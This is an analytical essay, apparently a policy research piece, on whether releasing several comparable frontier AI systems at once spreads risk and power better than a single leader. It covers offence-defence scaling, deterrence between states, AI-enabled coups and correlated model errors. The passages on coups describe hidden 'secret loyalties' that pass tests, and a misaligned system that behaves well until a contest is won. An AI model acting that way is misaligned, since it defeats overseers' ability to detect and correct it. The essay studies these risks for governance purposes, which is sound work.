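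A more basic problem, which analogies with states tend to hide, is that an AI system under its owner's control will resist a rival only if the owner permits it. A company that let its system break into a competitor's computers would be committing a crime in most countries, so a system acting lawfully could only report its suspicions to people and rely on them to act. A system that went further on its own initiative might well stop a rogue system, but it would itself have escaped its owner's control. Any scheme in which AIs police one another directly therefore requires either governments to authorise this in advance or considerable trust in systems that nobody is restraining.

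### Whether defence can keep up with attack

A balance among equal AI systems protects nobody if attack is much easier than defence, because the systems can destroy one another. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) studied how the relative ease of attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. They used contest success functions, which take each side's investment as input and return the likely result of the fight. For a ground invasion, the inputs are troop numbers and the result is how many attackers get across the border. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein drew on this work for their point that more investment may shift the advantage towards defence, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

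A small example shows how this works in software. Suppose that a program has 100 security holes, and that the attacker and the defender each find any given hole with probability p, independently. The defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker can then use, on average, 100 × p × (1 − p) holes:

| Share of holes that each side finds | Holes the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
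| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | about 1 |

Better tools on both sides help the attacker until each side finds half of the holes, and help the defender after that. But the defender has to find nearly all of them. At 99%, there is still a 63% chance that at least one usable hole remains, and at 99.9% the chance is about 10%. If the two sides use similar AI systems, they will tend to find the same holes, which is better for the defender than the table suggests. But similar systems could also miss the same holes, which only a differently built system would find.

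This reasoning depends on a fixed program that somebody can repair. But companies keep writing new code with new vulnerabilities, and some systems run for years without available patches. The reasoning applies even less well to biology, because nobody can patch the human body against every possible virus. Giving defenders the same model that an attacker uses to design a pathogen would not by itself enable them to vaccinate billions of people. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* puts the spread of AI-enhanced biotechnology and cyberattack tools first among the risks of a world with many powerful systems.

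Where repair is possible, the obvious remedy is to give defenders a strong model before anyone else gets it. The 30-day government access in the American framework of 2026 allows something like this. Each day of early access gives defenders one more day to make repairs. Suppose criminals need ten days with a new model to build a working attack, and a bank needs 45 days to find, test and install the repair. Without early access, the bank is exposed for 35 days. With 30 days of early access, it is exposed for five. If AI speeds up only the search for holes, and the bank still needs a month to test each repair, most of the exposure remains.

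A shared release date could prevent defenders from getting the models early, so the agreement would need an exception for them. That exception would give a powerful tool for attack to several outside organisations, any of which might leak or misuse it. Simultaneous release would also require many repairs at once, because several strong new models would start finding security holes in the same week. Defenders with early access to only one model would still be unprepared for security holes that only the others could find. For software security at least, staggered releases look somewhat better, unless defenders receive all the models well in advance.

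Safer design can reduce what an attacker gains from a single security hole. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers proved mathematically that it keeps programs separate. Each component can reach only the memory and functions it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one does not gain access to the rest. Autonomous systems built on seL4 withstood attacks in a challenge run by DARPA, the American military research agency. The essay also proposes that the National Security Agency tell American companies about the security holes it has found or bought, so they have time to fix them before the holes are made public. Neither measure depends on how many frontier systems exist or when developers release them.

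### Whether several systems are safer for people

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein begin their safety argument by supposing that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AGI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the winner is aligned. If a large population of AGIs survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and humanity will have powerful advocates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be more likely to survive in the second case. They add that people might keep some influence even if most of the AGIs are misaligned, much as small states gain influence by joining coalitions.

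The argument relies on there being many AI systems, but a simultaneous release would involve only a handful. If five systems each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned, there is a 59% chance that none is. How safe people would be also depends heavily on how many aligned systems are needed to protect them. The table compares one system with five.

| Chance that each system is aligned | One system, aligned | At least one of five aligned | At least three of five aligned | All five aligned |
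|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | 99% | 59% |

If one aligned system is strong enough to protect everybody, five systems are always safer than one. If the aligned systems have to outnumber the misaligned ones, having five helps only when each is more likely than not to be aligned. If a single misaligned system can cause a catastrophe that the others cannot stop, five are always more dangerous than one. The case for several systems therefore depends on the balance between attack and defence, which the thought experiment leaves out. It also depends on each system's chance of being aligned being independent of the others', which would not hold if the systems shared flaws.

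Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that several AGIs could fight a long and pointless war in which humanity becomes a civilian casualty, and that if such conflict is likely enough, people might do better to take a single gamble on one AGI. They don't estimate the yearly risk of human extinction in a world of several AGIs, but rough arithmetic shows when the gamble might become the better choice. If the risk is 2% a year, people have a 36% chance of surviving 50 years, compared with 10% in the single gamble. At 5% a year, that chance falls to about 8%, slightly worse than the gamble. Even at 2%, the advantage disappears after about 114 years unless somebody brings the risk down.

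Wu reaches the same preference by comparing the worst cases. Whether one AI or many take over, people might first become slaves, then become useless, and finally die when they get in the way. But Wu argues that a single ruling AI could exterminate humanity at will, whereas one of several AIs might interfere if it judged that extermination would benefit its rivals more than itself. This protection is weak. It fails if extermination benefits all of the AIs about equally, or if those that would lose out accept compensation, and it gives no AI a reason to restore people's freedom.

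*Multipolar AI is Underrated* focuses more on institutions than on contests between AIs. A single controlling organisation could lock in its own values, attract ruthless people to the top and give attackers and blackmailers a single target. A world of many AIs could suffer repeated takeover attempts and collective traps, in which individually sensible choices leave everybody worse off. The essay suggests only that the multipolar world might be the lesser evil, without trying to weigh the two sets of risks against each other. That caution seems reasonable, given how little anyone knows about the probabilities.

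A more ambitious hope is that people could tip a contest between two evenly matched systems by backing whichever treated them better, so that both would compete for human support. This works as long as the strength people can add exceeds the gap between the systems. If one system has a strength of 100, the other 95, and humanity 10, people can decide the outcome. If both systems then double in strength four times while humanity stays the same, they reach 1,600 and 1,520. The gap is now 80, so humanity's 10 is too little to decide the outcome, even though the ratio between the systems has not changed.

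People currently have far more influence than that, because they control the electricity, the chip factories and the law. Their influence will probably be greatest early on, while both systems still need people, and they could use it then to secure lasting protections. They would also have to know which system deserved their support, which is difficult if a misaligned system can behave well until the contest is over.

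### Whether a balance would include people

In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith objected that people can lose all their power to many competing AI systems just as they can to one. A balance of power protects those who hold some of the power, and having many AI systems does not ensure that people are among them.

Colonial history gives this objection some force. The European powers had fought one another for centuries, yet they divided most of Africa among themselves with fairly little fighting between them. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. In 1900, eight powers sent troops to China together to put down the Boxer uprising, though two of them, Russia and Japan, were at war with each other less than four years later. Rivalry did not stop these powers from cooperating against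 weaker peoples, and they did not extend to those peoples the rules that kept peace among themselves.

Rivalry between powers has sometimes protected weaker countries. Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer to a border with the other, though it lost a good deal of territory to both. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896 with the help of weapons obtained from Italy's European competitors. Both countries had their own working governments and armies, and something rival powers wanted. This suggests that competition among AI systems might protect people who kept real assets and could still act together, but would do little for people who had already handed everything over.

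The analogy probably exaggerates one danger, because European states did not answer to the people they colonised, whereas developers build AI systems to serve people and can still retrain or switch off the ones that do not. It probably understates another, because European empires depended on local labour, soldiers and taxes, which gave their subjects some leverage. AI systems that could run factories and power stations without human help would not depend on people in this way.

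### Deterrence between states

Governments might do the balancing instead of the AI systems. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang describe an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligent AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and could go as far as bombing data centres. Because every state knows this, none should expect such a bid to work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

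The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine that neither side will attack because the other could still destroy it in return. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, but a state facing a rival's bid for superintelligence has to act before the bid succeeds, since it may have no means of retaliating afterwards. It therefore needs to know how close the rival is, and it will be tempted to strike early if it is unsure. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that the mere appearance of a coming takeover could provoke a catastrophic pre-emptive attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope to reduce this danger by having states agree in advance on how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and accept some inspection of one another's projects.

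Their proposal has some advantages over a balance among AI systems. A state can check a rival without having an equally good AI, because missiles and ordinary hackers can damage a data centre. Governments already want to survive, so nobody has to build that motive into a machine. The people threatened with exclusion would also do the checking themselves, at least in countries capable of it, which partly answers Carlsmith.

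Detecting a bid for domination remains the weak point. Satellites can spot a very large data centre, but the difference between a commercial training run and a bid for domination may lie in software and in how a company uses the result. If better methods produce a sudden jump in capability on existing machines, rivals may have no new building to notice and little time to act. Sabotage also gets harder once a developer has copied its system to many sites.

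Deterrence between states also serves a different purpose from a common release by companies. It gives the United States no way to restrain one American company that pulls ahead of another, which is a matter for domestic law. A joint release by American companies might not reassure China, which could reasonably see several American systems as one bloc moving ahead. Including Chinese developers would be more reassuring, but only if each government could also see what the other's companies were running internally. The bid for dominance that these governments fear could take place entirely before release, so a government that took the threat seriously would have little reason to wait until the agreed release date to act.

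## Whether several systems would spread power among people

Four equally strong AI systems could keep one another from dominating and still leave almost everybody powerless if four companies own them or one government decides who may use them. An AI system holds power itself when it can act on goals that nobody gave it and nobody can stop it, while the people who control it hold power when it reliably does what they want. Better alignment reduces the system's own power and may increase that of its owner, who benefits most from its obedience.

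*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats advanced AI systems as a fourth holder of power in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. It claims that some AI systems already make important decisions with little human involvement, but not that they are persons. Separating these four holders shows that releasing several systems at the same time would not necessarily give ordinary people more power. The gain from having four systems instead of one could go entirely to the enterprises that own them, or to the state that supervises those enterprises.

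### How a small group could seize power with AI

Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI systems better than top human experts could remove this check. A leader could staff an army or a government with systems that obey only that leader. Whoever controls AI development could train systems that pass every test but later act on a secret loyalty. A few people could also have exclusive access to the best AI for weapons design, hacking, persuasion and political strategy.

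These dangers reinforce one another. A chief executive who has replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI systems could order them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation. That generation could pass it on to its successors, and eventually to systems that armies buy.

Forethought describes four routes to a coup that use military AI, and also considers conventional coups and the gradual removal of checks on a leader. The right-hand column below adds a rough judgement of how much several comparable systems with different owners would help.

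| Route | What the plotters need | Effect of several comparable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Giving orders to military AI | Autonomous weapons that put one person's commands above the law | Small, since every supplier's weapons may answer to the same commander |
| Secret loyalty in military AI | Control over how a developer trains its systems | Large, if rivals can inspect the systems and the army buys from several suppliers |
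| Hacking military AI | Far better hacking tools than the defenders have | Large, if defenders have a system as strong as the attacker's |
| Building an army in secret | AI that designs weapons, and automated factories | Moderate, since rivals may have similar technology but may not notice the factories |
| Conventional coup or gradual removal of checks | Superior strategy, propaganda or surveillance | Moderate, if opponents can use equally strong systems |

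Forethought thinks the risk is significantly higher if only one project develops frontier systems, but still serious if several companies are about equally capable. The two large effects in the table also depend on more than a shared release date. Auditors need access to a model's internal workings and training data to find a secret loyalty, and rivals don't get that access when the model is released. Even with access, auditors may miss the loyalty if their own AI is much weaker than the developer's.

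For military AI, Forethought recommends buying from several suppliers, so that none could stage a coup with its own share. Separate manufacturers would not be enough if they all used one developer's AI to design their weapons. Even with four independent suppliers, one that had subverted its systems would control a quarter of the force. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The remaining three-quarters would therefore have to be ready to intervene quickly.

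Its other safeguards include rules that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty, that government AI should not serve a party, and that no single person should command enough military AI for a coup. Developers would enforce the rules on AI behaviour with logs, audits and security that even their own executives could not bypass, and a test team would try to defeat these measures. Developers should also disclose what their internal models can do, since a model they never release might make a coup possible.

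Forethought proposes sharing each dangerous ability with a different group. It says strategic advice should go to nearly everyone, including all political parties. Hacking tools should go first to those who secure critical systems, and AI research tools to employees and auditors. Several government bodies should oversee weapons design. This is much more precise than a common release date, which treats all customers alike.

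Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but hopes that most potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they happened to have the means. That seems plausible for company executives, but less so for heads of state, some of whom have spent years weakening courts and electoral commissions.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks what would happen if the West merged its AGI projects into one. The merged project would have more resources than any project it replaced, and no Western rival with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would probably get worse ones. It would become more entangled with the American government, because several projects would have to share one president's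 attention.

A well-designed project could offset some of this, for example by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. But Forethought points out that this would be a policy choice, whereas competing companies have to sell their products to survive. The project's leaders could reverse the policy once the project was powerful enough to ignore objections.

The effect of a merger on racing is less clear. It would end most of the racing between Western companies, but regulation might also slow that race. Competition also does some good when companies scrutinise one another's systems or publish safety research to look responsible. Pooling Western chips might lengthen the American lead over China and leave more time to slow down later, but China could respond by merging its own projects. If pooling raised the lead from six months to twelve and China's response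 reduced it by eight, the United States would have a four-month lead, shorter than the one it started with. A merged project might also become bureaucratic and less inventive.

One project has fewer systems to protect from theft and more money to protect them, but it is a more attractive target and might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. Forethought expects that its model would be harder to steal but that more capable thieves would try, and does not know which effect is larger.

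Forethought's best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, though it is very uncertain. It calls the work a rough research note and lists seven ways the guess could be wrong. One is that it puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many others do, so a reader with a higher estimate might reasonably prefer centralising. Forethought is more confident that nobody should be very sure centralising would be good, and that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

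The comparison supports keeping several projects but does not show that they should release their systems together. If anything, it suggests that releasing together would spread power less than releasing separately. In Forethought's account, competition spreads power largely because companies try to sell better products sooner, and a common release date partly suspends that competition.

Forethought proposes limiting a runaway leader's advantage by helping its followers. The leader would have to sell cheap access to models close to the best available. It would also have to sell other projects the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing used for its best one. Effective computing counts better methods as if they were extra chips. If it grew tenfold a year, buyers would be at most about a year behind. That is a large gap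 when progress is fast, but the rule would limit the lead without making anyone wait.

### What the number of suppliers leaves out

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A single supplier gives an index of 100², or 10,000, and four equal suppliers give 4 × 25², or 2,500. If a leader had 70% of the market and three rivals had 10% each, the index would be 5,200, so equalizing their shares would cut it by more than half. Four equal suppliers would still make a highly concentrated market under the merger guidelines that American antitrust agencies issued in 2023, which set the threshold at 1,800. It takes at least six equal suppliers to get below that.

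The index measures sales, which are a poor guide to power over AI because a company that keeps its strongest system for its own use and sells nothing has a market share of zero.

The index also doesn't account for shared investors. Suppose one fund owns 40% of each of four equal companies, and a different founder owns the other 60% of each. The index is still 2,500. In 1986 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Steven Salop proposed a modified index, which later work extended to cases like this one. It assumes that managers act in their owners' interests, including any stakes those owners hold in rivals. If influence is proportional to ownership, each company's managers value a dollar of a rival's profit at 0.4² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or about 31 cents. The modified index is then about 4,800, close to the score for two equal companies. Economists dispute whether common owners weaken competition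 this much, but four separate companies do not necessarily have four independent interests.

A new AI company can depend on an established company it competes with. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that four leading Google researchers left to found Discovery Loop. Google's parent, Alphabet, is among the investors and will provide computing for at least the first year. Anthropic also has a computing deal with Google, its competitor.

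Chips can be more concentrated than the systems that run on them. If four equal developers bought all their chips from one supplier, the index would be 2,500 for AI systems and 10,000 for chips, and the chip supplier could decide which developer grew. Developers are trying to escape this dependence. Nolan notes that in June OpenAI unveiled its own chip, built with Broadcom, that Meta has been developing its own, and that Anthropic is hiring a chip design team. Custom designs help less if the same few factories make all of them.

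The index would also stay the same if one government could decide who may buy from every developer. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that membership of the government's "trusted partner" programme, which gives access before public release, may be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that decisions about who may use these models are quietly moving out of open politics. The programme is officially voluntary, so it is hard to say how far this control extends. But a customer whom the government turns away gains nothing from having four suppliers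 if all four comply. A common release date could make such control easier, because one refusal would delay every system at once.

### Developers left outside the agreement

An agreement to release together can also concentrate the market by shutting out smaller developers. Suppose four large companies have 20% each and ten small ones have 2% each, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 1,640. If the agreement drives out the ten and the four divide the market equally, the index rises to 2,500. The market is then more concentrated than before, though much less than one with a runaway leader and an index of 5,200. Whether the agreement spreads power therefore depends on what would have happened without it.

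A common release date could favor established companies even if nobody intended it to. A start-up that spends $20 million a month and finishes its system six months early needs another $120 million to cover the wait, while an established company can fund itself from sales of its older systems. A start-up that narrowly misses the date may have to wait for the next one. Customers may also treat membership in the arrangement as a mark of safety, and members may learn things about one another's plans that outsiders do not. Antitrust law is partly meant to stop competitors from arranging markets in this way.

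The closest real example is the confidential American framework for pre-release review, although it sets no common release date. Administration officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August 2026. Two days later, Nolan reported that smaller and open-source laboratories feared such frameworks would entrench closed models that appeared to have government approval. The framework excludes open models, and some developers thought this would push their customers towards the approved alternatives. Some observers, however, thought the exemption could help companies that were catching up by leaving them fewer obstacles. Companies that work with open models did not know whether they could submit one for review.

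Accounts of who took part in the talks differ. Gold (2026) wrote in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration generally excluded smaller and open-source companies, but Fortune (2026) reported that "a variety of smaller companies" attended the August meeting. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) found that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework.

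In September, 28 organisations joined the complaint. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench their models and enable regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its own regulation. The signatories ranged from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, and none was an AI laboratory. According to Conner, the government had still not published the framework by mid-October.

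So far these are fears, many of them from anonymous sources, and nobody has shown that a small developer lost a customer or delayed a product because of the framework. But secrecy makes such harm hard to prove, and it keeps companies from preparing for the rules. A common release agreement could avoid much of the problem by publishing its entry rules, admitting any developer that meets them, and exempting systems well below the frontier. The exemption would reduce safety only slightly, because those systems are too weak to dominate the others.

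### Releasing open weights instead

When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone with suitable computers can run and alter it. This spreads power further than a joint release of closed systems, because no company can cut off a user or raise the price, and no government can recall the copies. Rigsby, in *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models*, describes a letter in which Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and 22 others argue that wider access would strengthen American innovation. Some of the signatories would benefit from wider access, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that such models run on, but that does not make their argument wrong.

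The same openness makes misuse harder to stop, because users can remove a model's safeguards and run it where nobody keeps logs. As an invented example, suppose a million people have access to a system, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being someone who would use it to cause a catastrophe. With no safeguards, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%. If a company's safeguards stop 99% of such people, the chance falls to about 1%. If four companies release equally dangerous systems and their safeguards fail independently, a determined person can try all four, and the chance is about 4%. Open weights bring the chance back towards 63%. The comparison hardly matters for a model that cannot help anyone cause a catastrophe.

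Forethought accepts this trade-off between coups and misuse. It thinks developers can make most abilities public with negligible risk. It would have developers share the dangerous ones with auditors, government safety institutes and more than one branch of government, so that no single group has sole access.

Open weights also do less to spread power among people than they seem to, because large companies still have more computing power and any stronger models they have not published.

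The decision may not be up to the leading American developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, who says the voluntary framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced open models from China. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told the industry in August they were considering whether to extend the framework to open weights. Extending it might affect American developers, but copies of Chinese models would remain in circulation.

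Developers could also combine the two approaches by releasing closed systems together and publishing the weights a year later. Defenders would then have a year to find and fix security holes while companies could still block dangerous requests. The delay would help much less in biology, where vulnerabilities can't be fixed quickly.

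## Whether systems built separately fail separately

Several systems are safer than one only if a flaw in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Wider access to AI does not protect people from a flaw that every available system has.

Suppose four developers each release a system, and each system has an independent 10% chance of being misaligned. The chance that all four are misaligned is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. The chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. With a single system, both figures would be 0.1. Four independent systems are therefore a thousand times less likely than a single system to leave people without an aligned one, but more than three times as likely to expose them to a misaligned one.

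### What a common cause does to the odds

Reliability engineers have long known that the assumption of independence is the weak point in this sort of calculation. Four cooling pumps make a reactor much safer than one, unless a single flood can stop them all. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lecture slides, stress that failures with a shared cause can defeat redundancy, and credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on such failures.

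The simplest way to allow for such failures is the beta-factor model, which dates from 1975. It splits each component's risk into a part peculiar to that component and a fraction, β, that comes from a cause it shares with the others. The model assumes that every component in the group fails if the common cause occurs, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual, explains. If each of n systems has a risk p, the probabilities are roughly:

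- all fail: βp + (1 − βp) × ((1 − β)p)ⁿ
- at least one fails: 1 − (1 − βp) × (1 − (1 − β)p)ⁿ

If 30% of each system's risk has a common cause, then βp is 0.03 and the remaining risk is 0.07. The chance that all four systems are misaligned rises to about 0.03, almost all of it from the common cause. The chance that at least one is misaligned falls to about 0.27.

| Share of each system's risk that has a common cause | At least one of four misaligned | At least three misaligned | All four misaligned |
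|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 32% | 1.3% | 1% |
| 30% | 27% | 3.1% | 3% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Whether several systems are safer than one still depends on whether disaster requires every system to be bad or only one. If all must be bad, four systems are safer than one even when 30% of the risk is shared (3% against 10%), but the shared risk cuts their advantage from a factor of a thousand to a factor of three. If one is enough, four are more dangerous (27% against 10%), though a common cause slightly reduces the danger by making the failures coincide. Adding more systems does not reduce the shared risk. With 20 systems and the same β, the chance that all are bad is still 3%, while the chance that at least one is bad rises to 77%.

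The model is crude, since a real shared cause might affect only two of four developers. It also treats risk as a failure rate, which engineers can estimate for components such as pumps from long records. No such records exist for advanced AI, and much of anyone's 10% estimate reflects doubt about whether current alignment methods work at all. If they do not, they will probably fail for every developer that relies on them, so β could be well above 30%.

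### An experiment with ordinary software

Software engineers tried the same safeguard decades ago. In N-version programming, several people each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the majority's output counts as correct. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. The expected gain in reliability depended on programs written independently also failing independently.

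*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a large test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a small program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted each version only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all the versions on a million more. A version failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a thoroughly checked reference program.

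Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent, and on two tests eight programs failed together. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher or classroom does not explain the joint failures.

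Some of these faults came from misunderstanding the mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest that ordinary testing may remove one person's slips more easily than it removes common misconceptions.

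A calculation from their figures shows that diversity still helped considerably. The average version failed on about 700 of the million tests. In a randomly chosen group of three versions, at least two would fail together on about 37 tests, compared with about one if failures were independent. Using three versions instead of one therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 19, rather than the factor of more than 600 expected with independent failures. A vote among all 27 would have been right every time, since no more than eight versions failed on any test, but a joint release of frontier systems would involve a number much closer to three.

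The experiment used one problem, and the longest program had about a thousand lines. Knight and Leveson say that their result may not extend to other programs, but it does refute the idea that separate authorship is enough to produce independent failures.

### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Language models are easier to compare, because thousands of test questions already have agreed answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a leaderboard run by Stanford and 349 on one run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The comparison covered only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so that two good models would not seem alike merely because both were often right. On Stanford's leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly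 among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face's, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Kim and colleagues found that choosing models from different companies made little difference to how often the models agreed on their errors. After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on their errors only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies on Stanford's questions, and about seven points more often on Hugging Face's. More accurate models agreed more, even when their developers and architectures were different.

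Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy: the mistakes of leading models became more similar as the models became more capable. Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will still agree on 82% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, they are halfway from 82% to full agreement, so their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A score of zero means that they agree no more than independent models would. The full measure also accounts for the models' confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

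Part of that trend may come from the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined more than 12,000 questions. All 37 models got 160 of them wrong, and the models sometimes agreed on a "wrong" answer because the question was flawed. Flawed questions can make up a larger share of a model's errors as it improves. If two questions on a 100-question test have a faulty answer key, they account for at most two of the 50 errors of a model that scores 50%, but up to two of the five errors of a model that scores 95%. Two excellent models could therefore appear to share many mistakes on questions they both answered correctly.

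In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The average model was wrong on about 325 items, so all nine models shared roughly 16% of its errors, which is a rough equivalent of β for this task.

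Kohli also calculates how many independent votes the panel was worth. By his formula, k models with an average error correlation of r are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)r) votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and four would be worth about 1.8. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 2.6. The panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old. It is also debatable whether disagreeing with most people about an ambiguous sentence is an error. Human annotators share errors too, but by the same measure they were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

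Comparing systems in pairs can miss the worst case, in which all of them fail at once. Suppose three systems face four equally likely situations. In one arrangement, all three fail in the first situation and each fails alone in one of the others. In a second arrangement, a different pair fails in each of three situations and none fails in the fourth. In both arrangements, each system fails half the time and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as they would if their failures were independent. But all three fail together a quarter of the time in the first arrangement and never in the second.

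*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures it on 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on 5.2% of the mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% that their pairwise correlations predicted. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, and faulty answer keys could account for some of them. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model always answered correctly, but when the models had to write their own answers to questions from the same test, all of them failed on 12.7%. The multiple-choice result is less reassuring than it looks, because with 67 models and only a few options, at least one model will usually pick the right answer by luck.

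For a scheme in which one system checks another, the most useful figures come from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They tested 15 open-weight models on factual claims and measured how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models' error rates are p and q and their errors have a correlation of r, that chance is:

pq + r × √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

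Using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for the same family. With another type of classifier, it was slightly higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The formula helps explain why the lower correlation made so little difference. If two models each err 10% of the time, they will both accept the same false claim 4.2% of the time at the higher correlation and 3.3% at the lower one. Halving both error rates while keeping the higher correlation would reduce this to 2.0%. A more accurate checker from the same family may therefore be more useful than a less accurate one from a rival company.

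All of these studies measure wrong answers, not misaligned goals. They are direct evidence of whether one system would notice another's mistakes, but weaker evidence that rival systems would pursue the same harmful goal, since two models can both misjudge a sentence without sharing any dangerous tendency.

### Why rival systems resemble one another

Rival developers draw much of their training data from the same public websites, books and code, so a falsehood common in those sources will reach all of them. They also use similar methods, first training a model to predict text and then rewarding it for answers that people approve of or that pass automatic tests. If that process rewards a model for appearing to succeed when it has failed, it can do so at every company. Competition makes developers' methods more alike, because they have good reason to copy a technique that works for a rival.

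Staff carry methods and assumptions with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Discovery Loop's came from Google. Developers also train models on other models' answers, which can pass on errors along with knowledge. This can happen unintentionally, since a good deal of internet text now comes from AI.

Nobody has established how much each of these causes contributes. Company, architecture, size, accuracy and the other features that Kim and colleagues tested explained between a third and two-thirds of the variation in agreement, depending on the data. In one pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. A government that approved them as independent checks on each other would probably have been mistaken.

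Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers create diversity deliberately, by looking for ways in which all the copies could fail together and changing the designs to prevent it. An agreement between AI developers could similarly require some of them to use different data or training methods, though this might reduce their systems' performance and would mean disclosing methods they prefer to keep secret. Without such a requirement, an agreement could even make the systems more alike. For example, a shared pre-release review would remove the faults it catches from every system but might leave the same undetected faults in all of them.

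### The test incidents of 2026

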